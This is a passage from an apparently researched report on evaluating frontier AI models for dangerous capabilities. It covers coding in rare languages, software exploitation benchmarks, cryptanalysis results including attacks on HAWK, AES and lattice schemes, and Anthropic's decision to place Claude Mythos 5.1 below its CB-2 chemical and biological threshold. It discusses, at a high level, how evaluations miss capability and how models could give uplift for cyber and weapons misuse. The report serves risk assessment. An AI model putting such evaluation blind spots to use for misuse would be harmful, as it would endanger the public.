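Specialised training can therefore create a spike that a general score does not show. The adapted model's average on six general benchmarks rose only from 79.0% to 79.8%, and its score on one of them, MMLU, fell by 2.3 points. *ChemEval* (2024) found that some earlier specialised models were generally better at chemistry even when they had become worse at understanding scientific literature and following instructions.

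A model's general rank is still useful for deciding where to begin. Without extra training, the Qwen model ranked last on FrontierMat, as one might expect from its size. But a rank applies only to the version tested, and outsiders can train an open-weight model further. Chen and colleagues drew on more than two million papers. Needing that many would be a serious obstacle for many groups, but not for a well-resourced team.

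Repeating a test after further training can show improvement only if the first score left room for it. On MaScQA, a set of 650 materials questions from a graduate entrance examination, the Qwen model scored 94.8% before the extra training and 94.9% after it.

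## Code: programming languages, software exploitation and cryptanalysis

Developers can deliberately make a model's capabilities uneven through specialised training, but ordinary training data can have the same effect because the internet holds far more material on some subjects than on others. This is easy to study in code, because a researcher can keep a programming problem the same, change only the language, and check each answer by running it. A single coding score averages over the differences between languages. It is also a poor guide to whether a model can find security flaws in software, turn a flaw into a working attack, or break the mathematics behind encryption.

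### The same task in another language

Researchers have compared languages in this way since at least 2022, when MultiPL-E translated two sets of Python problems into 18 other languages. The models of that time are obsolete, but newer benchmarks use the same idea. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested four models on three benchmarks in nine languages, without worked examples. It grouped the languages by how much code exists for models to learn from.

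| Group | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | Python, Java | All four models did well |
| Low-resource | R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | Lower scores, but in several cases close to the first group |
| No-resource | Gleam, MoonBit | Clearly behind both other groups |

In the middle group, even the open models solved more than half of the tasks on the first attempt in 20 of 30 cases. Earlier research had found these languages much harder for models. One possible reason for the improvement is that training on a popular language also helps a model with a similar but rarer one. This may also explain why models can do trivial tasks in languages that barely appear in their training data.

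A benchmark limited to Lua and R would therefore suggest that rare languages are no longer much of a problem. *CangjieBench* (2026) argues that such languages are a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar ones, because they have long histories and still appear in training data. It uses Cangjie, a general-purpose language released in 2024, and has 248 tasks that require writing either a function or a class (a unit of code that groups data with functions).

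A new programming language can test performance on unfamiliar code only until models are trained on it. *CangjieBench* comes with reference solutions and a public replication package, and Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Fable 5.1, so newer models may have seen both the language and the answers. Evaluators therefore have to keep finding new languages, much as Tu needed newly published proteins to rule out memorisation.

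A low score in a new language may also be easy to raise. *CangjieBench* notes that earlier studies mostly used direct prompting, so it compares several kinds of method on the same tasks and reports how many tokens each uses. A coding agent can read a language's manual, run the compiler and correct its mistakes. If a threat model involves software in an uncommon language, a poor result from direct prompting is weak evidence that the language would stop a determined user.

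### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To attack software, an attacker usually finds a flaw in a program and then develops an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not. Anthropic reported a leap in both skills when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found strong support for a leap in exploitation, but could not tell how large the practical gain in finding flaws was.

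On Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks, which mostly test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5). Much of the jump came from tests on known flaws in real software, on simulated networks and on smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). On CyScenarioBench, where a model must complete a whole simulated operation, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%.

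AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* similarly found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The model completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch attributes this partly to early tests that used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the first benchmarks used to compare them. The gap became visible when harder tests appeared.

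The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be well below 100%. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its 898 real flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires. Epoch therefore treated 65% as the maximum, so a raw score of 50% counts as 77% of what is achievable. The raw score alone would make the model's room for improvement look much larger than it is.

### Why the gain in finding flaws is unclear

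Every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code was saturated, so Epoch instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The timing fits the release of Mythos Preview, but spending on the search for flaws rose at the same time. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used the model to secure their software. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

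Epoch cites two pieces of evidence that older models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a startup, reports that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This is suggestive, though recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The second comes from curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch infers that the earlier tools had already found nearly everything the model could find. That is reasonable, but a library with few flaws left is also a poor test of how much better a new model is.

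Mythos Preview's clearest gains were in sorting the findings. It raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves reviewers a lot of time. Epoch attributes part of this to the model's skill at exploitation, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. A sharp improvement in one subdomain can therefore make a model more useful in a neighbouring one, even if its ability there has barely changed.

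Later tests have added more evidence on exploitation than on discovery. Mythos 5 raised the CyScenarioBench score to 36.7%. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the tests in its system card. One of the tests in the card, Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz benchmark, was the closest Epoch had found to a discovery test on which scores could still rise. But it also measures exploitation, and outsiders cannot run it.

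Anthropic's safeguards already treat the two skills differently. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for flaws, but its filters block riskier cyber requests. This makes measuring the skills separately more important, because an overall cyber score cannot show how much ability each rule allows or blocks. A threshold for the whole domain has the same limitation. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cyber capabilities. The label alone does not show which skills took the model over the threshold.

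### A benchmark for breaking ciphers

Cryptanalysis is the study of breaking ciphers and related schemes, whether through weaknesses in the mathematics or mistakes in a program. Programmers can usually patch a mistake, but a break in a cipher affects every system that uses it, and replacing a standard takes years.

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, July 2026) tested five models on 191 tasks. Most tasks use schemes entered in competitions run by the US standards agency, NIST. Of the 191 schemes, 49 have known practical attacks. Almost all of the other 142 have none, so Fluri and colleagues also made three weakened versions of each. A model succeeds if it produces a working attack in at least one of two runs.

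| Schemes | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known practical attack | 75.5% | 73.5% | 85.7% |
| Weakened, easy | 17.1% | 22.1% | 35.7% |
| Weakened, medium | 8.6% | 13.6% | 23.6% |
| Weakened, hard | 7.7% | 7.0% | 16.9% |
| The same schemes at full strength | 6.7% | 5.9% | 8.9% |

Anthropic rates Opus 4.8 as more capable than Sonnet 5 at cyber tasks. It thinks any cyber skill in Sonnet 5 probably comes from general ability, as the general factor would suggest. It is less clear which model is better at cryptanalysis. Opus 4.8 did better on the easy and medium versions, but Sonnet 5 was slightly ahead in the other three rows. The difference in the first row is a single scheme, 37 against 36, which could easily be chance.

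Sonnet 5 also found a design flaw in one full-strength scheme. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported the flaw before. Mythos 5 found it independently, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. One discovery is not enough to rank the models, but an evaluator who used the general cyber rating to choose which models to test for cryptanalysis could have skipped Sonnet 5.

The five models together broke 14 of these schemes at full strength, but only two because of a real flaw in the design. Two more had gaps in their written specifications, and the other ten had ordinary programming mistakes in the sample code. Counting all 14 as broken ciphers would therefore overstate the models' skill at cryptanalysis.

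The models differed much less in spotting weaknesses than in turning them into working attacks. On most failed tasks with known attacks, a model had identified the right weakness but then run out of time or budget. Epoch's review of software flaws also found clear differences between models in exploiting flaws, but unclear differences in discovering them.

Models could have remembered some of the published attacks, so Fluri and colleagues included a scheme whose efficient attack was published in May 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. They varied how much data a model could request, and four of the six models tested succeeded at one or more settings. None reproduced the published method that the researchers consider strongest. Two models succeeded with limited data but failed with unlimited data, which should have been easier, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model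 lacks the skill.

Fluri and colleagues could not test two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, because the models' safeguards blocked the tasks. They could use Mythos 5 only through colleagues at Anthropic, where three of the team work. Safeguards against misuse can also stop outsiders from measuring a model's capabilities in a subdomain unless the developer gives them special access.

### What a longer search found

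Much larger budgets produced results that the benchmark could not have shown. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two from Mythos Preview. The first weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. For the smallest version, it cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The second sped up the best attack of its type on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The AES attack remains completely impractical, and neither result affects any system in use.

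Each result cost about $100,000. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours, and the person supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The supervisor's lack of specialist expertise matters for threat models in which a shortage of experts limits attacks, although the supervisor was not a novice and few people could spend as much.

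The model's first response on AES was that there was nothing easy left to find. After a researcher insisted that it look for new ideas, it generated a billion tokens of output. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure. This is an extreme case of the elicitation problem, because the successful attempt took far more time and money than a routine test would.

The AES result was also harder to check than the HAWK result. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers a key. The AES attack is too slow to run, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident in a method that the model had found in a week. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, calls the two findings "very different in quality". *CryptanalysisBench* accepts only attacks that run, so it would have given the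 AES result no credit. A benchmark with automatic grading can therefore miss theoretical advances, which may be the first sign that a model is getting closer to breaking a standard in real use.

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview on 7 April. At launch, it reported that the model could find programming mistakes in cryptographic software. It told HAWK's designers about the mathematical weakness in June and published it on 28 July. The model's ability in cryptanalysis therefore became public more than three months after the first outside users had access. According to Anthropic, models a year earlier could not break even the most basic ciphers, so testing them would have given little warning.

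### The lattice results

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a more theoretical set of results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A lattice scheme hides a secret in a grid so that it is easy to recover with the key and very hard without it. NIST's standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. Both standards are forms of post-quantum cryptography, meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM.

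The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For a lattice with a fixed number of structured parts, each of size n, the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. For large enough n, it grows far more slowly than the number of steps in an exponential attack, which multiplies by a constant factor each time n increases by one.

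An attack whose step count grows more slowly can still take more steps at the sizes people use. The table compares two hypothetical attacks, an old one that takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one that takes n^(10 × log₂ n).

| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2⁶⁴⁰ steps |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ steps |

The new attack performs better only in the last row. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by adding more structured parts, so they stay at the small end of the scale.

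Anthropic shared the findings on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation against the two standards than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. It would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even their smallest versions. CIRG still expects the attack to improve soon. It recommends that organisations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, since quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

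NIST (2026) wrote on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, and urged organisations to speed up the transition. Ryan advised those who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. Anthropic was somewhat less reassuring about the long term. It said the results lower its confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

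The algorithm is a major research result with no practical use to an attacker, so a risk evaluator has to assess the model's ability separately from the harm it could do at present. Testing only for working attacks would have found no danger, and testing only research skill might have exaggerated it.

### Whether the labs had tested for this

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US government bodies said AI companies had disclosed a separate set of discoveries, affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had found flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum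 standards.

The researchers made these discoveries while testing unreleased models, so testing did find something important before the public had access. The companies say they test cryptographic ability before release. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than intended.

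The public record does not show when this testing began or how thorough it is. Anthropic announced in July that it would use *CryptanalysisBench* to track progress. Its September system card for Mythos 5.1 lists four cyber capability tests (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym), all of which concern flaws in software. Anthropic also refers to a wider internal set of tests, which may include cryptanalysis. Older benchmarks touch on the subject too. Cybench, for instance, includes cryptographic puzzles, but these have deliberately planted weaknesses, and Mythos Preview had nearly reached full marks on Cybench as a whole.

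The December statement gives no scores and does not identify a level of cryptanalytic skill that would delay a release. In chemistry and biology, by contrast, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 against its published CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. Outsiders can dispute that judgement, but they have much less information for assessing cryptanalytic skill.

CIRG has asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each. The amount of effort matters because a failed search is reassuring only if it was serious. Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice schemes with ordinary computers. However, CIRG notes that OpenAI's refutation of a well-known conjecture about hard problems has separately led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, also using ordinary computers.

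Some of this information may be worth keeping secret, because a complete list of the systems that resisted attack would help readers work out which ones did not. The companies could still tell governments and trusted experts what they had tested, and publish the details once the vulnerable systems are out of use.

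## A risk decision that rests on a model's weaknesses: Claude Mythos

Anthropic's September 2026 decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 is an unusually well-documented judgement about chemical and biological risk. The model did well on both automated tests for CB-2, the threshold for replacing a rare specialist. Anthropic still placed it below that threshold because people who had worked with the model found weaknesses that such a specialist would not have. The decision therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that those weaknesses are real and that a team could not work around them.

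### Strong test results, weak judgement

Anthropic regards the scarcity of specialists as the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind, so both automated tests measure skills that a specialist might need. In the RNA test, the model receives a set of sequences with a score for each, without being told what the scores mean. It then has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Its average result was above the 90th percentile of the 57 human participants at prediction and above the 75th at design. In the other test, the model judged whether altered versions of the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. Using only its own knowledge, it did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a specialist protein model.

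Anthropic describes the skills in both tests as necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold. A low score would therefore have been reassuring, but a high score could not show that the model had crossed it.

The case against crossing the threshold came from human testers, who reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced an idea they considered new and tended to arrive at the same design however they prompted it. Its strategic judgement was poor, since it built on whatever framing the user supplied, and its plans were too optimistic and didn't account for how errors compound over a long project. It almost never invented a citation but sometimes misreported what a paper had found. It also presented guesses as firm figures and produced plans that ignored stated limits on staff and laboratory space.

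Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. No expert in Anthropic's tests has yet given any model a 4.

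### Why one weak stage can decide the outcome

Anthropic's reasoning is a bottleneck argument. Developing a new weapon takes several abilities. A well-resourced team already has some of them and could get others from the model. But neither the team nor the model supplies a specialist's ideas and judgement, so the team still needs a specialist. If all of this is true, the model's strengths elsewhere do little to change the result.

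An average can hide a weak stage that makes a whole project likely to fail. Suppose a project has five stages that must all succeed, and a team using a model has a 0.9 chance of success at each of four stages and a 0.1 chance at the fifth. The average is 0.74, but if the stages are independent, the chance of completing the project is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066. The table compares two improvements that raise the average by the same amount. All of these numbers are invented.

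| Chance at each of four stages | Chance at the fifth | Average | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.066 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

Making the four strong stages perfect increases the chance of success by about half, while raising the weak stage to 0.5 multiplies that chance by five. An evaluator who looked only at the average would see no difference between the two changes.

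Real stages are rarely independent. A good team tends to do well at all of them, so success at one makes success at the others more likely. This correlation helps little when one stage is very weak, because the chance of completing the project can't exceed the chance of success at the weakest stage. Correlation could raise the result in the first row of the table from 0.066 to at most 0.10, and the result in the last row from 0.33 to at most 0.50.

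Mistakes can also carry over from one stage to the next. An unnoticed error in an early plan may ruin a later stage that the team would normally manage nine times out of ten. Testing the stages separately, with correct inputs, would then overstate the chance of completing all of them. The right figure for each stage is the chance of success given what the earlier stages produced.

Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. A stage with a 0.1 chance of success will succeed at least once in seven independent attempts about 52% of the time. But repetition only helps if the attempts differ and the team can recognise the one that worked. Mythos 5.1 kept returning to the same design, and its mistakes often took expertise to notice, so repetition would probably have helped much less than this calculation suggests.

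### A real weakness or a poorly elicited one

A false valley, meaning an apparent weakness caused by poor elicitation, is especially serious in a bottleneck argument. The conclusion may be wrong if testers underestimate the model's ability in the weak area that decides the case, whereas slightly underestimating one of its many strengths would not change the conclusion.

Anthropic tried better prompts and supporting software, which reduced the weaknesses somewhat, but the lack of ideas and the gaps in knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". This is good evidence that the lack of ideas, at least, was a real weakness. It is weaker evidence about judgement and calibration, which Anthropic does not list among the problems that persisted.

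The tests may also have understated the model's capabilities. The red teamers generally used an earlier version that lacked the usual safety training and occasionally refused or underperformed on hazardous questions. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version. It readily observed similar weaknesses in the finished model, but accepts that the difference modestly lowers its confidence.

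Anthropic also thinks that even researchers with a lot of experience using models have difficulty getting the most scientific help out of them. If so, an expert's rating partly measures how well the expert used the model. This could explain why one chemistry expert found the model useless while two others compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, although the three may also have worked on different problems.

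The cryptography results are a reason for caution about any finding that a model has no new ideas. Mythos Preview, an earlier and weaker model, found its attack on AES only after a researcher insisted that it keep looking. Weapons research differs from cryptography because nobody can check an idea by running a program. Still, a model that seems to lack ideas in a short exercise may produce some after a much longer search.

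An outside review of the public evidence, also from September 2026, raised a related concern about the RNA test. It estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. The participants could spend two to three hours on the test, and specialists in this field earn the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, which cost about $50. The review recommended that Anthropic raise the model's budget, publish scores at several budgets or justify the current one.

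In one version of the test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 more resources: 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. The model improved on every measure, so its standard score was not the best it could do. But because it received the reports along with the larger time and token budget, the result does not show how much the budget alone helped.

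A higher RNA score would not have changed the decision, because Mythos 5.1 was already strong at that task and the weaknesses that kept it below CB-2 were in open-ended research. A larger budget for open-ended problems, with blind grading of the results, would better test whether the valley was false.

### What the rest of the team could supply

Even a real weakness protects against misuse only if the team cannot get the missing capability elsewhere. Specialist programs made up for Claude's limited knowledge of sequences in the protein-design campaign, and a colleague with the right training can make up for some weaknesses in judgement.

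Anthropic's crop-defence exercise tested something close to this. All five teams used the model; two had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and had the highest score for innovation. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

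The exercise does not necessarily contradict the finding on CB-2, even though generalists with the model did nearly as well as specialists. The specialists may not have been among the few world-leading experts that the threshold refers to, and the teams only had to write a plan. The specialists also noticed a technical trade-off that the model had missed, and such an oversight could matter much more in a real project than in a plan. In addition, five teams were too few to detect a moderate advantage for specialists.

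Users' knowledge seems to have mattered in red teaming too. Experts judged the scenarios they developed with the model to be largely feasible. When Anthropic gave similar instructions to its STEM Fellows, reviewers rated the fellows' plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said they had to rely on their subject knowledge to ask questions that drew out useful answers.

The four weaknesses therefore do not support the decision equally. Anthropic says catching a misreported paper takes "domain familiarity", which a well-resourced team could get from an ordinary scientist with a doctorate. The same scientist might also reject a laboratory plan that needs twice the available staff. Poor ideas and poor strategic judgement are more convincing bottlenecks, because good ideas and judgement are closer to what a world-leading specialist would contribute and harder for the rest of the team to supply.

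A model that cannot replace a specialist can still be harmful. In June, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

### The same weaknesses in later models

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1 and found no improvement on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Anthropic (2026) adds in its summary of the model that Opus 5.5 sometimes misrepresented the literature because it relied on papers' abstracts. That sounds like one of the easier weaknesses to fix, since a user or a better research tool could make the model read the full text.

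The Mythos 5.2 card in November left the decision unchanged. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the card's biology section, according to which the new model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. Anthropic found it highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

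The card also reports signs of progress. Graders estimated that a team without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports that teams wrote with it in 16 hours, nearly double the estimate of 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In two research scenarios, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But the report with the best overall score came from a team of experts in the field, and no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the judgement needed to produce a workable plan still seemed to be missing.

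Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what higher result would have put a model over the threshold. He also expects that someone will eventually find a way around these failures, and is not convinced that this kind of testing would reveal the change in advance.

A weakness that lasts through several models is more likely to be real, since different versions and different testers would have to produce the same false result. It may still disappear quickly. Claude's advantage on real over shuffled protein sequences tripled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which came out ten weeks apart. Models no longer made several of the laboratory-planning mistakes that had held back novices in 2025 a year later. No comparable jump in strategic judgement has appeared in public tests, but these cases show that a developer has to recheck the bottleneck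 for every version.

Other decisions also depend on this one. When Anthropic released the small model Haiku 5.5 in October, it ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risk because the model was not at the frontier. On the RNA test, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of sequences better than Mythos 5.1 did, but it struggled to use its predictions in design. Anthropic estimated that Haiku 5.5's abilities in the area were well below those of Mythos 5.1 and other models already judged to be under the CB-2 threshold, and concluded that Haiku 5.5 was under it too. If the finding on Mythos 5.1 was wrong, this argument is much weaker, though Haiku 5.5 may well be below the threshold anyway.

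### How much a few experts can establish

The outside review agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. Its main criticism was that the decision depended heavily on the subjective judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry. All the automated tests in that part of the system card concern biology, so the chemical part of the finding relies even more on those three people.

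Three ratings are too few to rule out disagreement from a substantial minority of experts. If one in five qualified chemists would have given the model the top score, a random panel of three would still have a 51% chance of including none of them. More experts would help, but the review warned that such slow expert evaluation may become impractical as models improve and testing time before release shrinks. It called for new automated tests aimed at bottlenecks and noted that Anthropic did not seem to have added one for CB-2 since May.

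*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating safety evaluations like laboratory experiments, asking what each one measured and which claims the result supports. For example, a model that can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed. Batalis does not mean this as a criticism of evaluations, since a well-designed test can be valid without supporting a broader claim.

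The same questions apply when a result suggests that a model is safe. Anthropic's red teaming measured what a small group of people got from the model in limited time, mostly using an earlier version. The results support the claim that these people did not get the ideas and judgement of a world-leading specialist. It is reasonable to infer that a determined, well-resourced team could not do so either, since several models have shown the same weaknesses, but nobody has tested this directly.

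The review's other major concern was the lack of independent assessment. For autonomy risks, Anthropic had METR test Mythos 5.1 and reported its findings. For chemical and biological risks, outsiders helped produce the evidence. Frontier Design Group took part in the crop exercise, Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA test, and the red teams included external experts. But Anthropic disclosed no outside judgement on whether the model had crossed the threshold. The review suggested that an assessor could at least examine all the unpublished data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion.

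Anthropic's periodic risk reports leave a similar gap. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, can request an external review of a report but had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic defends its use of human judgement by arguing that automated tests also have limits. They are short and designed to bring out particular skills, so they may miss general improvements that make biological research more productive. They may also miss what happens when people use a model in real research. These limits are a good reason to keep expert testing, and they make the size and independence of the expert panel more important.

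### Safeguards below the threshold

Anthropic placed both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold but still gave them broader biology safeguards than weaker models. These safeguards also restrict research that could serve either medicine or weapons. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If the CB-2 judgement was wrong, these safeguards would reduce the harm, but less so for vetted users whom Anthropic allows to use Mythos with fewer restrictions.

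The threshold has also changed. An earlier version was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' published terms. The new version requires a model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it may have mattered, because a model that significantly helps well-resourced actors, as Anthropic believed Mythos 5 could, seems closer to the old description than to the new.

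The new wording makes a bottleneck argument easier to apply, because a model that lacks any essential part of the specialist's contribution does not cross the threshold, even if it removes several other obstacles. The June 2026 post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that missing evidence tends to count towards a finding of "not crossed". It proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks.

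In the five-stage example, a warning level could apply when the model's chance of success at the weak stage rose from 0.1 to 0.3, long before it could replace a specialist. The chance of completing the whole project would already have tripled, from 0.066 to 0.20. To use this level, a developer would have to decide in advance which stages are bottlenecks and test each one separately, instead of waiting for experts to report what the model still gets wrong.

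## Choosing subdomains from a threat model

Before a developer can set warning levels for the stages of a harmful project, someone has to list the stages. Evaluators do this by working backwards from the harm. They ask experts what a person would have to do to cause it, which steps are hard and where a model could help, and then write safe tests for those steps. Each subdomain on the resulting list is a stage of a project, and may draw on several branches of biology or chemistry, or on none.

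### The Frontier Model Forum's three methods

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three methods common among leading developers: relative capability assessments, bottleneck assessments and threat simulation assessments. The Forum is an industry body, and some of these developers are members.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already assessed. The new model is acceptable if it is less capable than a model that was safe without safeguards. It is also acceptable if it is about as capable as a model that is safe with safeguards and the developer will give the new model similar ones. The assessment takes only days because most of the tests are automated benchmarks. Developers prefer benchmarks that correlate strongly with many other abilities, because they can then estimate performance in dangerous fields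 without testing each one. They therefore rely on the general factor and hardly choose subdomains at all. The Forum acknowledges the method's main weakness, which is that two models can do equally well on general tests even though one is more capable in a narrow field that matters for risk.

Small gains can also add up. If each version can score up to three points more than the last without prompting a closer look, ten versions can gain 30 points. Some developers decide in advance that a certain gain, or a certain length of time, will trigger a fuller assessment. This prevents the problem only if they measure the gain from the last full assessment, not from the last version.

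The choice of baseline also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model with an open-weight model and concludes that Beam does not materially increase biological-weapons capability. The reasoning is sensible, since people who can already download similar help gain little from another source of it. But the conclusion would be the same if both models were dangerous, and each stronger open-weight release makes it easier for a new model to pass the comparison.

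A bottleneck assessment tests for specific abilities that experts think would remove a barrier to severe harm. Anthropic's CB-2 decision used this kind of reasoning. Experts choose the subdomains based on past cases and their knowledge of what is difficult. Evaluators then use benchmarks, red teaming and sometimes controlled trials, and often compare the results with those of human specialists. For a model near a threshold, this takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings raise questions.

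This method can work with few subdomains, since one missing ability may be enough to stop a project. The main danger is that experts pick the wrong bottleneck. A model may fail at thinking up new threats, for example, and still help in ways that nobody tested. Checking more than one stage gives some protection. Suppose experts are 80% sure that each of two stages is necessary, and a model fails at both. If the experts' errors are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the stages is necessary. If both judgements rest on the same assumption, the chance could be as low as 80%.

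The Forum also warns that new tools, or a second model with complementary strengths, may get a user past a bottleneck that the tested model could not remove alone.

In a threat simulation assessment, people or models carry out a large part of a threat scenario in a safe form. For biology, evaluators usually compare novices using a model with novices using only ordinary resources. The scenario determines which skills matter, so evaluators don't have to guess the bottleneck beforehand. The Forum calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests running them periodically on representative models, since testing every release this way may not be feasible.

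The 2025 laboratory trial with novices, for example, took eight weeks to cover one workflow. A researcher who worked on it explained in a post for METR (2026) that the trial was necessary because strong scores on written questions did not show what a novice could do in a laboratory.

The main threat to validity is that the simulation differs from a real attempt. A trial that supplies a laboratory, materials and a clear goal removes obstacles that an attacker would face, so it may overstate the risk. A small sample or a short deadline may hide a real effect. Results also depend heavily on the form of the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group on computer-based work. The gain in the laboratory trial was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

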